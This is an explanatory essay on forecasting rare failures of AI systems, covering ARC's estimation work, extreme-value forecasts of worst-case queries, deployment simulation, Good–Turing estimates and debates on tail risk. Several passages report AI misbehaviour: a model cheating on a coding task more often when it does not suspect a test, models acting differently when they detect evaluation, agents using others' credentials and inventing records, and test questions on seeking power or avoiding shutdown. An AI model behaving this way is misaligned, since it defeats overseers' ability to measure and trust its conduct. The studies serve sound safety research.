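Wu and Hilton compared two ways of estimating how often a model produces a rare output: searching for inputs that produce it, and extrapolating from the model's activations. They used language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any in commercial use. They generated the inputs with eight recipes, each producing strings of randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words), such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code or English words in no sensible order. The rare output was a particular token that the model seldom ranked as the most likely to come next, which stood in for a harmful behaviour.

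To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each recipe. They then chose targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which favoured input tokens that raised the target's score. One treated each position in the input separately, while the other changed inputs one token at a time and could use combinations of tokens. The other two methods did not search for inputs that produced the target. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), recorded the activations just before the model's output and split each into two parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target. This assumes that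 the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. For importance sampling, treating positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and using combinations worked better on the larger ones. The simplest method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the leading token's, was barely better than making the same guess for every target.

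This was a mixed result for ARC. QLD showed that a model's internals carry some information about events absent from the sample, but searching for inputs was still more accurate. Wu and Hilton argue that internal methods are worth pursuing anyway, because they could let developers train against failures that nobody can find. By contrast, training against an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them.

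### The cost of guessing too low

The choice of the best method depends on which errors matter most. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

This formula gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, which is a problem because importance sampling often returns zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. But fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has when assessing a real system.

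In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the formula with a more flexible one:

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for a zero finite, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. After rescaling so that rarer targets count as much as common ones, setting $\alpha$ to 2 and $\varepsilon$ to zero gives Wu and Hilton's formula. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction has a penalty of about 3.

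Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. It scores activations by how far the target token is behind the leading one, and selects among them in repeated rounds until the target token ranks first. They tested it on the same models and inputs that Wu and Hilton used.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, QLD did better than the new method. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest targets, so it incurs the heavier penalty less often. The importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets, so their success in the earlier experiment depended partly on the fitted curve.

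A regulator deciding whether to allow a potentially catastrophic system might therefore sensibly choose QLD, because false reassurance could do far more harm than a delay. A company deciding which of a thousand possible faults to investigate might prefer the new method, since inflated estimates would waste its engineers' time. Neither could rely on the estimate alone. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimate as a diagnostic, not a certificate of safety, partly because the altered activations may not match any input that a person could type.

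The probabilities used as ground truth in these experiments are also uncertain for the rarest targets. A target with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a typical error of 48%. The experiments also test for a single odd token after a random string, which is very different from an agent carrying out a harmful plan over many steps in response to ordinary requests. Nobody has shown that these methods work on models or tasks of that kind.

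### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then moved to simpler networks. In 2025, its *Competing with sampling* set the more concrete goal of predicting a network's output better than random sampling does. ARC's researchers conjecture that for any type of network, some method that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved a version of this for one simple case, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights and random inputs from a normal distribution. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks the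 averages, the variances and higher-order cumulants, which describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve.

For the same amount of computing, sampling had about 1,000 times the squared error of the best versions on networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The theory predicts that wider networks would restore the advantage.

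The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Plain sampling would need more than 6 million samples to match that accuracy. The method continued to beat the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well on running time, because small extra steps take up most of that time.

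Extending these estimates from random networks to trained ones is hard because training selects weights for what they do, so an estimator that treats them as random can be badly wrong. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this worked slightly worse than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable once training had changed the weights.

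Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the plan for closing this gap. Researchers would monitor training, record each piece of structure as it forms in the weights, and pass this information to the estimator. They would then train the model to lower its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe. Monitoring training may be essential, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a finished model's weights could be scrambled like that, researchers could not learn its structure by studying them.

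Much of the plan is still undeveloped. ARC's researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial example of recording structure and using it, and they have spent little time on real-world inputs, which nobody can describe with a formula. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also questions what would make an explanation of limited size, which has to leave out most of a model's behaviour, include a hidden intention to deceive, since that intention contributes nothing to the model's performance in training. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in a 2026 comment that most such questions now had clearer answers, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

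In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, notes that existing methods break down as networks get deeper and calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard".

Paul Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026 to work on this programme. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

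## Can a small test forecast the worst case at full scale?

A test of 1,000 queries can often predict, to within about a factor of ten, how a language model will respond to the most dangerous query among tens of thousands. The prediction assumes that the worst failures in use are more extreme versions of what the test contains. It will be too low if the test misses a rare cluster of dangerous queries, and it can be wrong in either direction if the model responds differently to queries that look like tests.

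### Extreme value theory

Engineers who build flood defences must plan for water levels that nobody has measured. A town may want a wall that holds back a thousand-year flood when its records cover only 50 years. Extreme value theory lets the engineers extrapolate by fitting a curve to the highest water level from each year and extending it to rarer floods.

The method works because very different distributions have similar tails. Under broad conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. If a river's ten-year flood reaches 3 metres and its hundred-year flood reaches 4, the three types give different levels for rarer floods.

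| Type | Effect of making the flood ten times rarer | 1,000-year flood | 10,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Adds the same amount each time | 5 m | 6 m |
| Fréchet | Multiplies the level by the same factor each time | 5.3 m | 7.1 m |
| Weibull | Adds less each time, up to a limit (here, half as much each time) | 4.5 m | 4.75 m |

The engineers can't tell from two measurements which row applies, and the choice matters more the further they extrapolate. They must also assume that future floods will have the same causes as past ones, because a record of floods from spring snowmelt is a poor guide to floods from a hurricane.

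### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They started from each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a failure. This probability is informative even when the test produces no failures. For example, two queries may both get a refusal, but one may have a one in a million chance of drawing a harmful answer and the other one in a trillion.

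The researchers converted each probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, 0 for 37% and 4.6 for 99%. It has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can keep rising without the probability exceeding 1.

They then assumed that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, this means that for high scores

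$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

To find $a$ and $b$, a tester measures the scores of $m$ queries and keeps the ten highest. She treats the highest as the score that one query in $m$ exceeds, the next as the score that two in $m$ exceed, and so on, and fits a straight line by least squares. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast for the worst query in $n$:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, each tenfold increase in $n$ raises the forecast score by the same amount. For example, one query in 100 might have an elicitation probability of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 at least 0.0001.

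| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second probability were three times lower or three times higher, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be 0.003 or 0.06, respectively. Using ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but ten is still a small number.

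Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, which they call the aggregate risk, can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If the line in this example holds, and users send 100,000 queries once each, that chance is a little over 10%, because many queries slightly less dangerous than the worst also contribute.

They expect a Gumbel-type tail by analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. The general theorem guarantees only that the tail will be one of three types, and only under its conditions, so the evidence for the Gumbel type has to come from experiments.

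### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main experiment, a version of Claude that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then used four models' word probabilities to calculate how likely each model was to respond with a specific harmful sentence, without generating any answers. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

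The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The many ordinary queries determine the shape of the bell curve's tail, whereas the straight line is fitted only to the most dangerous ones.

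The forecasts missed by an average factor of about 50 for the line and 250 for the log-normal fit. The largest misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. The line's average miss fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000 queries, while the log-normal fit barely improved.

The difference was greater for forecasts of how common dangerous queries would be, meaning queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold. The line was off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the log-normal fit. Slightly underestimating the worst scores can make a dangerous query seem thousands of times rarer than it is.

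A specific sentence is an imperfect stand-in for a harmful answer, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a key word. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would produce the key word more than half the time. Sampling answers takes far more computation than calculating from word probabilities.

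The researchers also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions with one option to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. On questions where the test found no instructions that made the bad option more likely than not, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Developers most need forecasts for these questions. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it would do with real tools.

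None of the forecasts went beyond 1,000 times the size of the test. A popular service handles billions of queries, and checking a forecast at that scale would mean generating that many. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale, but nobody has confirmed it.

### Why the line tends to overpredict

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies the sources of the method's errors and finds that the method overpredicts on average even when the true tail is perfectly straight.

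The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the score that one query in 1,000 exceeds. On average the highest score is above that level, because it can be far too high but is rarely far too low. The tenth-highest score is usually close to the level the method assigns it. A line through the ten highest scores therefore rises too fast, by about 32% on average according to Schwarzer and Niekum's figures, and the error grows as the line is extended further. If the tail in the worked example were exactly straight, a forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 would on average give a score equivalent to a probability of about 0.06, instead of the true 0.017.

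Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts were slightly too high, and that the error grew as they extrapolated further. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but developers can't rely on forecasts to err in that direction.

The shape of the true tail can increase or cancel the bias. The forecast is even more likely to be too high if high scores become rare faster than the straight line implies, and it may be too low if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum examined four measurements, including reply length and toxicity, on a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The shapes of the tails differed greatly and changed with sample size, so no single correction would work for all of them.

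### Clusters of failures that the test misses

The more dangerous error occurs when failures come from a separate cluster of queries, such as requests in an unusual format that the model's safety training did not cover. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to this cluster. A test of 1,000 queries will contain none of them with probability

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

Among 100,000 uses, about ten will fall in the cluster, and the chance that none will is below 0.005%. So the test will usually miss the cluster, even though users will almost certainly encounter it.

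The line then describes only the ordinary queries. In the worked example, it would still give 0.017 for the worst of 100,000 queries. If each query in the cluster has a 50% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the true figure is at least 0.5, and ten such queries would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer. The ten highest scores in the test could still lie on a perfect line, so a good fit doesn't rule out this error.

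A somewhat larger test does not solve the problem. By the rule of three, 30,000 queries would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the cluster. But if only a few of the ten highest scores came from the cluster, they would tilt the line, and the forecast would depend heavily on how many the test happened to contain. The test would need well over 100,000 queries, more than the deployment it is meant to predict, for all ten to come from the cluster.

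Real failures probably form clusters. Schwarzer and Niekum cite earlier work in which harmful prompts fell into several distinct groups. Testers can use importance sampling to measure a cluster they already suspect, but they need a different approach for kinds of events that nobody has seen before.

### Training models whose failures are easier to forecast

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so developers may be able to change it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose adding the forecast error to the quantity that training minimises. At each step, they randomly divide a pool of tasks into a small test set and a much larger set that stands for deployment. They fit the line to the test set, compare its predictions with the highest scores in the larger set, and calculate

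$$L = \sum_j w_j\,(\hat{Q}_j - Y_j)^2$$

Here $Y_j$ is the $j$th-highest score in the larger set, $\hat{Q}_j$ is the line's prediction of it, and the weights $w_j$ give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal importance. Training adjusts the model to reduce $L$. The researchers draw a new division of the tasks at every step, because the model learns to fit those particular tasks if the division stays the same.

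A model can also become predictable by becoming uniformly bad. In one demonstration, the model had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Before training, the line predicted that the worst prompt would extract the password with probability 0.35, but the true probability was 0.93. After training, both figures were 0.98, so the forecast was accurate but the model was less safe. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that would reduce the forecast error by making the model riskier on a task. They also penalised changes to its ordinary behaviour.

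The main password experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. For each password, the researchers prepared 1,870 prompts, including six attacks that a search program had optimised against the model. They fitted the line to 44 prompts and checked it on 891 others, so the optimised attacks were usually absent from the smaller set and present in the larger one. On passwords not used in training, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 57 to about 2. Ordinary fine-tuning to keep the password secret improved the forecasts much less and changed the model's responses to normal conversations over 100 times as much.

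Both kinds of training cut the worst prompt's chance of causing a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. That made leaks almost impossible, so nobody would need an accurate forecast for this game. The method would be more valuable for failures that training can reduce but not remove, but the experiment did not test any of those.

In the other experiment, an agent had to cross an 8-by-8 grid to reach a goal. About one in 650 layouts was full of traps, and the rest had none. The researchers used 96 layouts to forecast the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score across 1,920 layouts. Their method cut the shortfall in the worst layouts to less than a third of its original size. It also reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning (15-fold). When the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, the reduction was 52-fold with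 their method and 26-fold with ordinary fine-tuning.

The results were much weaker on a larger language model, partly because its failures were easier to forecast to begin with. With Qwen3-8B, the squared error in the password game fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with about 60 for the small model. This version had only three runs, too few to show how the effect changes with model size.

A more basic limit is that the final check used new passwords but no new types of attack, since the training pool already included optimised attacks. The method can bring a known cluster into line with the rest of the tail, but neither experiment shows that it would do the same for a cluster missing from the training pool.

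### Models that suspect a test

These forecasts assume no distribution shift between test and use. But users change their behaviour, attackers adapt to the model's defences, and developers give models new tools. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. A language model can also respond differently to the same query when it classifies the situation as a test.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% after peralice added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very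 tentative.

A fivefold difference like this would distort a forecast without being noticeable in the test results. If the model in the worked example were five times less likely to misbehave in the test than in use, two measurements would still define a line, but the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be about 0.005 instead of 0.017. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, any forecast from that test would be useless.

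Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether agents respected warnings, and that the gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57 to 84% of test runs and in 5 to 24% of real ones.

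The purpose that the models inferred for the test seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 61% of runs in which they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings. They succeeded in only 23% of runs in which they inferred that the aim was to resist malicious instructions, which would make ignoring a warning look correct. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this directly. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially improved its performance, and telling it the wrong one substantially worsened it. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

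A developer therefore can't correct test results with a standard adjustment for models behaving better when observed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on this test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking models even though its failure rates were wrong.

The problem may grow as models improve. OpenAI finds that more capable models are better at spotting artificial data and contrived obstacles, so a new generation may recognise a test that seemed realistic to the previous one. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Reading the models' reasoning for signs that they suspect a test may also become less useful, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder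 to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Tests drawn from real conversations

One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described such a method, which they call deployment simulation. They took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release.

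The method made tests look much more like real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, simulated conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured. When a rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where they could be compared with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, because many rates had barely changed.

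The largest forecasting error was for a behavior in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and acted as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly.

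Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that change. OpenAI uses another language model to imitate the responses of these tools. In a check on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing, when the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated responses can still reveal a test built from real usage.

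Because outside researchers can't use a company's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

Using real conversations makes a test more representative, but the test can still miss rare clusters. A simulation of a million conversations would include about 100 from a cluster that makes up one in 10,000, enough to measure it well. But it would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and that failure would occur about 100 times in a service with a billion conversations. Old conversations also can't show how a model will use a tool that earlier models did not have.

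OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures too rare to appear in ordinary traffic. The agents repeatedly change the task and check the model's response, and they have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. Jones and colleagues point out that it can also find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones because it tests the wrong cases.

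They suggest continuing to forecast after release. Operators could keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities among real queries, refit the line as new queries arrive, and estimate how much longer the system can run before the risk becomes too high. This would reduce the gap between test and use, and a new cluster of queries would start to affect the forecast once the first few appeared. That would help only if those first queries did not themselves cause the disaster.

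## What can be estimated about events nobody has foreseen?

People can use a record of past incidents to estimate how likely the next one is to be of a kind they have never seen, but not how much harm it would do. Nassim Taleb concludes that planners should limit their exposure to rare disasters instead of trying to calculate the odds. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, disagrees because he thinks many extreme events have different causes from smaller ones and give warning signs.

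### Taleb's case against calculation

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) accepts that statistics works well when tails are thin, or when it matters only whether an event happens, not how large it is. He thinks statistical estimates become dangerous when the tail is long and the size of the loss matters. The size of the loss matters, for example, when an AI agent can damage a company's data.

Rarer events take longer records to measure, so people know least about the events that do the most harm. They rely on theory instead, but many theories that fit the same records give different probabilities for events in the tail.

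That disagreement can be large even if everyone accepts the same type of distribution. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. With an exponent of 3, one loss in a million exceeds 100, and losses that large add 0.00015 to the average. With an exponent of 2, one loss in 10,000 exceeds 100, and losses that large add 0.02, about 133 times as much. An exponent $\alpha$ estimated from $n$ losses has a typical error of about $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, so 25 losses are too few to distinguish an exponent of 2 from 3 reliably.

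Tail risks can be estimated from enough data if the form of their distribution is known, so Taleb was too general when he told a US congressional committee, in *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, that they are "not possible to measure, neither mathematically nor empirically". With 2,500 losses from a distribution known to be Pareto, the typical error in the exponent would be about 0.05, and the estimated contribution of losses above 100 would usually be right to within a factor of two. But no company has records of 2,500 serious AI accidents, and none could be sure that their distribution was Pareto.

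Long tails also mean that disasters have no typical size. A woman of 90 can expect to live about another 4.7 years, and that number shrinks as she ages. With market losses, the expected excess over a threshold grows as the threshold rises. By Taleb's figures, a loss known to exceed 5 units averages about 8, and one known to exceed 50 averages about 80. A stress test built around one imagined crisis is therefore a poor guide to the next crisis.

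Taleb's best-known example is a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days and then kills, as the farmer had expected to do. On its last evening, the turkey could have used the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that its daily risk of being killed was below one in 333. The rule fails here because the days were not independent trials.

Taleb also argues that a bad estimate can be worse than none, because people act even on numbers they know are unreliable. But a company that releases a system has already judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a figure.

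### Dragon-kings

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) calls extreme events "dragon-kings" when they are larger than the rest of their distribution would suggest and come from a separate mechanism, often a feedback loop. His simplest example is a market that falls by 10% on three days running. A one-day fall of that size happens about once in 1,000 trading days. If the days were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 4 million years. Yet several crashes that large have happened within decades, because each fall during a crash makes the next more likely.

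Sornette therefore studies whole runs of losses instead of single days. About 99% of the runs in 20 years of the Nasdaq index fitted one distribution, and the rest were too large to belong to it. He admits that no single method identifies dragon-kings and that researchers need several. Each extra method also gives them another chance to find an outlier by luck.

If feedback causes an extreme event, people may be able to see it building up. In the earlier model of trading programs that sell when prices fall, a shock shrinks to a tenth of its size in just over one round of selling when there is one program. This takes 8 rounds with five programs and 22 with six, and with seven the shock grows. Someone who measured only how long prices took to settle could tell that the market was becoming unstable before any crash.

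The best evidence for such warnings comes from engineering. As engineers increase the load on a carbon-composite rocket tank, they can hear small cracks forming faster and faster before the tank bursts. Sornette says the European aerospace industry routinely uses a prediction method based on this pattern.

He expects no warning of extreme events when the parts of a system influence one another only weakly, because large events would then start just like small ones. In an experiment he cites, rats given a low dose of a seizure-inducing drug had seizures that followed a power law, while rats given a high dose also had an excess of very large ones. Researchers disagree about whether earthquakes have dragon-kings. Some found too many large earthquakes along particular faults, and others replied that the excess disappears when the region is analyzed as a whole.

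Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, says that warning signs show that a change is near but not when it will come. He reports that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of large falls in Chinese shares. Those successes mean little without a count of false alarms. Suppose a crash begins in one month out of 100, and a method warns of 90% of crashes but also raises an alarm in 5% of ordinary months. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

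For AI systems, this approach is useful only when something measurable builds up before the failure. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could have watched the queue of requests from its cars grow, but there is no similar buildup to watch before a car encounters a stop sign printed on a shirt.

### Black swans in an unchanging world

People often blame black swans on a world that changes unpredictably. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that they can also arise in a world whose rules never change, when people misjudge both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. In their definition, the event is an action in a particular situation that meets two conditions:

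$$R - u(R) < -C$$

$$w(F) - w(F') = 0 \quad\text{although}\quad 0 < P < \varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the true value of the event, which is negative for a loss, and $u(R)$ is the value people perceive. Under the first condition, they underestimate the loss by more than some large amount $C$. $P$ is the event's true probability, $F$ is the combined probability of this event and all rarer ones, and $F'$ is the same sum without this event. The function $w$ describes how people distort probabilities. Under the second condition, they treat the event as impossible although it has a small probability below $\varepsilon$.

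Suppose a company has an AI agent tidy its files with an access token that also opens its live database. Each run normally saves $10, but one in 1,000 deletes the database, at a cost of $100,000. The managers believe this can't happen, and if asked, they would guess that a deletion would cost $1,000, because they have backups. Let $C$ be $50,000 and $\varepsilon$ be 1%. The managers underestimate the loss by $99,000 and treat a probability of 0.1% as zero, so the deletion meets both conditions. They expect to gain $10 a run, but the true average is a loss of about $90. The disaster can happen without any change to the agent, the token or the database.

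More experience may not correct such a mistake. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent with distorted perceptions can learn more and more accurately about the world it perceives while a gap remains between that world and the real one. If the company's logs record every near miss as an ordinary software error, longer logs will only make the managers more confident, so they need someone to check what the token can do.

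The definition is hard to use in advance because it requires knowing the true probability and loss. Its contrast with a changing world is also weaker than it sounds, since Lee and colleagues show that any black swan fits their unchanging case over a short enough period. Their main example is the bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. They say that only investors' perception of the bank changed in that time, but a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so this was a real change in its circumstances.

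### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on an easier question at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes it with an urn of coloured balls. If someone draws balls one at a time and puts each one back, what is the chance that the next will be a colour not yet seen?

Replace the colours with kinds of incident, and let kind $j$ have probability $p_j$. The chance that $n$ independent incidents include none of kind $j$ is $(1-p_j)^n$. On average, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is therefore

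$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n$$

Now count the kinds that appear exactly once among $n+1$ incidents. The single appearance can fall in any of $n+1$ places, so the expected number of such kinds is

$$\sum_j (n+1)\,p_j(1-p_j)^n$$

Dividing this by $n+1$ gives the first sum exactly, an identity that *Forking* (2026) also uses. In practice people have $n$ incidents and not $n+1$, so they divide the number of kinds seen once, $\Phi_1$, by $n$:

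$$P(\text{next incident is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

If 40 kinds of incident appear exactly once among 10,000 incidents, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of an unseen kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This estimate requires no list of the unseen kinds and no assumption about how many there are.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) applies the formula to a language model that answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once. The formula therefore estimates a 3/15, or 20%, chance that another answer would have a new meaning, and the true figure in this example is 21%. The close match is partly luck. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error can be as high as about $0.61/n$, so the typical error can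 reach 20 percentage points with 15 answers and 0.8 points with 10,000. If only 40 kinds of incident appeared exactly once among 10,000 incidents, the typical error would be nearer 0.1 points.

A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds will appear in a further $tn$ incidents:

$$t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

Here $\Phi_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. Suppose 40 kinds have appeared once, 20 twice and 12 three times. For another 1,000 incidents, $t$ is 0.1 and the formula predicts about 3.8 new kinds. For another 100,000, $t$ is 10 and the first three terms are 400, −2,000 and 12,000, so the result is useless. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the formula can become unstable when $t$ exceeds 1, that is, when the new incidents outnumber the old.

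The most important omission from these estimates is severity. If the next incident has a 0.4% chance of being a new kind, and a new kind causes a loss of 1, novelty adds 0.004 to the expected loss per incident. If the loss is 100,000, novelty adds 400. The number of kinds seen only once is the same in both cases. Good–Turing therefore doesn't refute Taleb. It estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, for which he accepts statistics, while he objects to estimates of the size of the loss.

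The estimate also gives only the combined probability of everything unseen, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes from the probability of each unseen outcome. Its value depends on how finely analysts sort incidents. If they merged the 40 kinds seen only once into broader groups with other incidents, the estimate could fall to zero even though no one would be safer.

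Finally, the formula assumes that future incidents come from the same distribution as past ones. The turkey's 1,000 days were all of one kind. Because no kind of day had occurred exactly once, the formula gives an estimate of zero for the chance of a new kind.

### Koopman on surprises in driving

Engineers can make a system safer by fixing each kind of surprise as it appears, but how well this works depends on how many kinds there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds in which a driverless car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first four rows below are his, and the last two follow from his assumptions.

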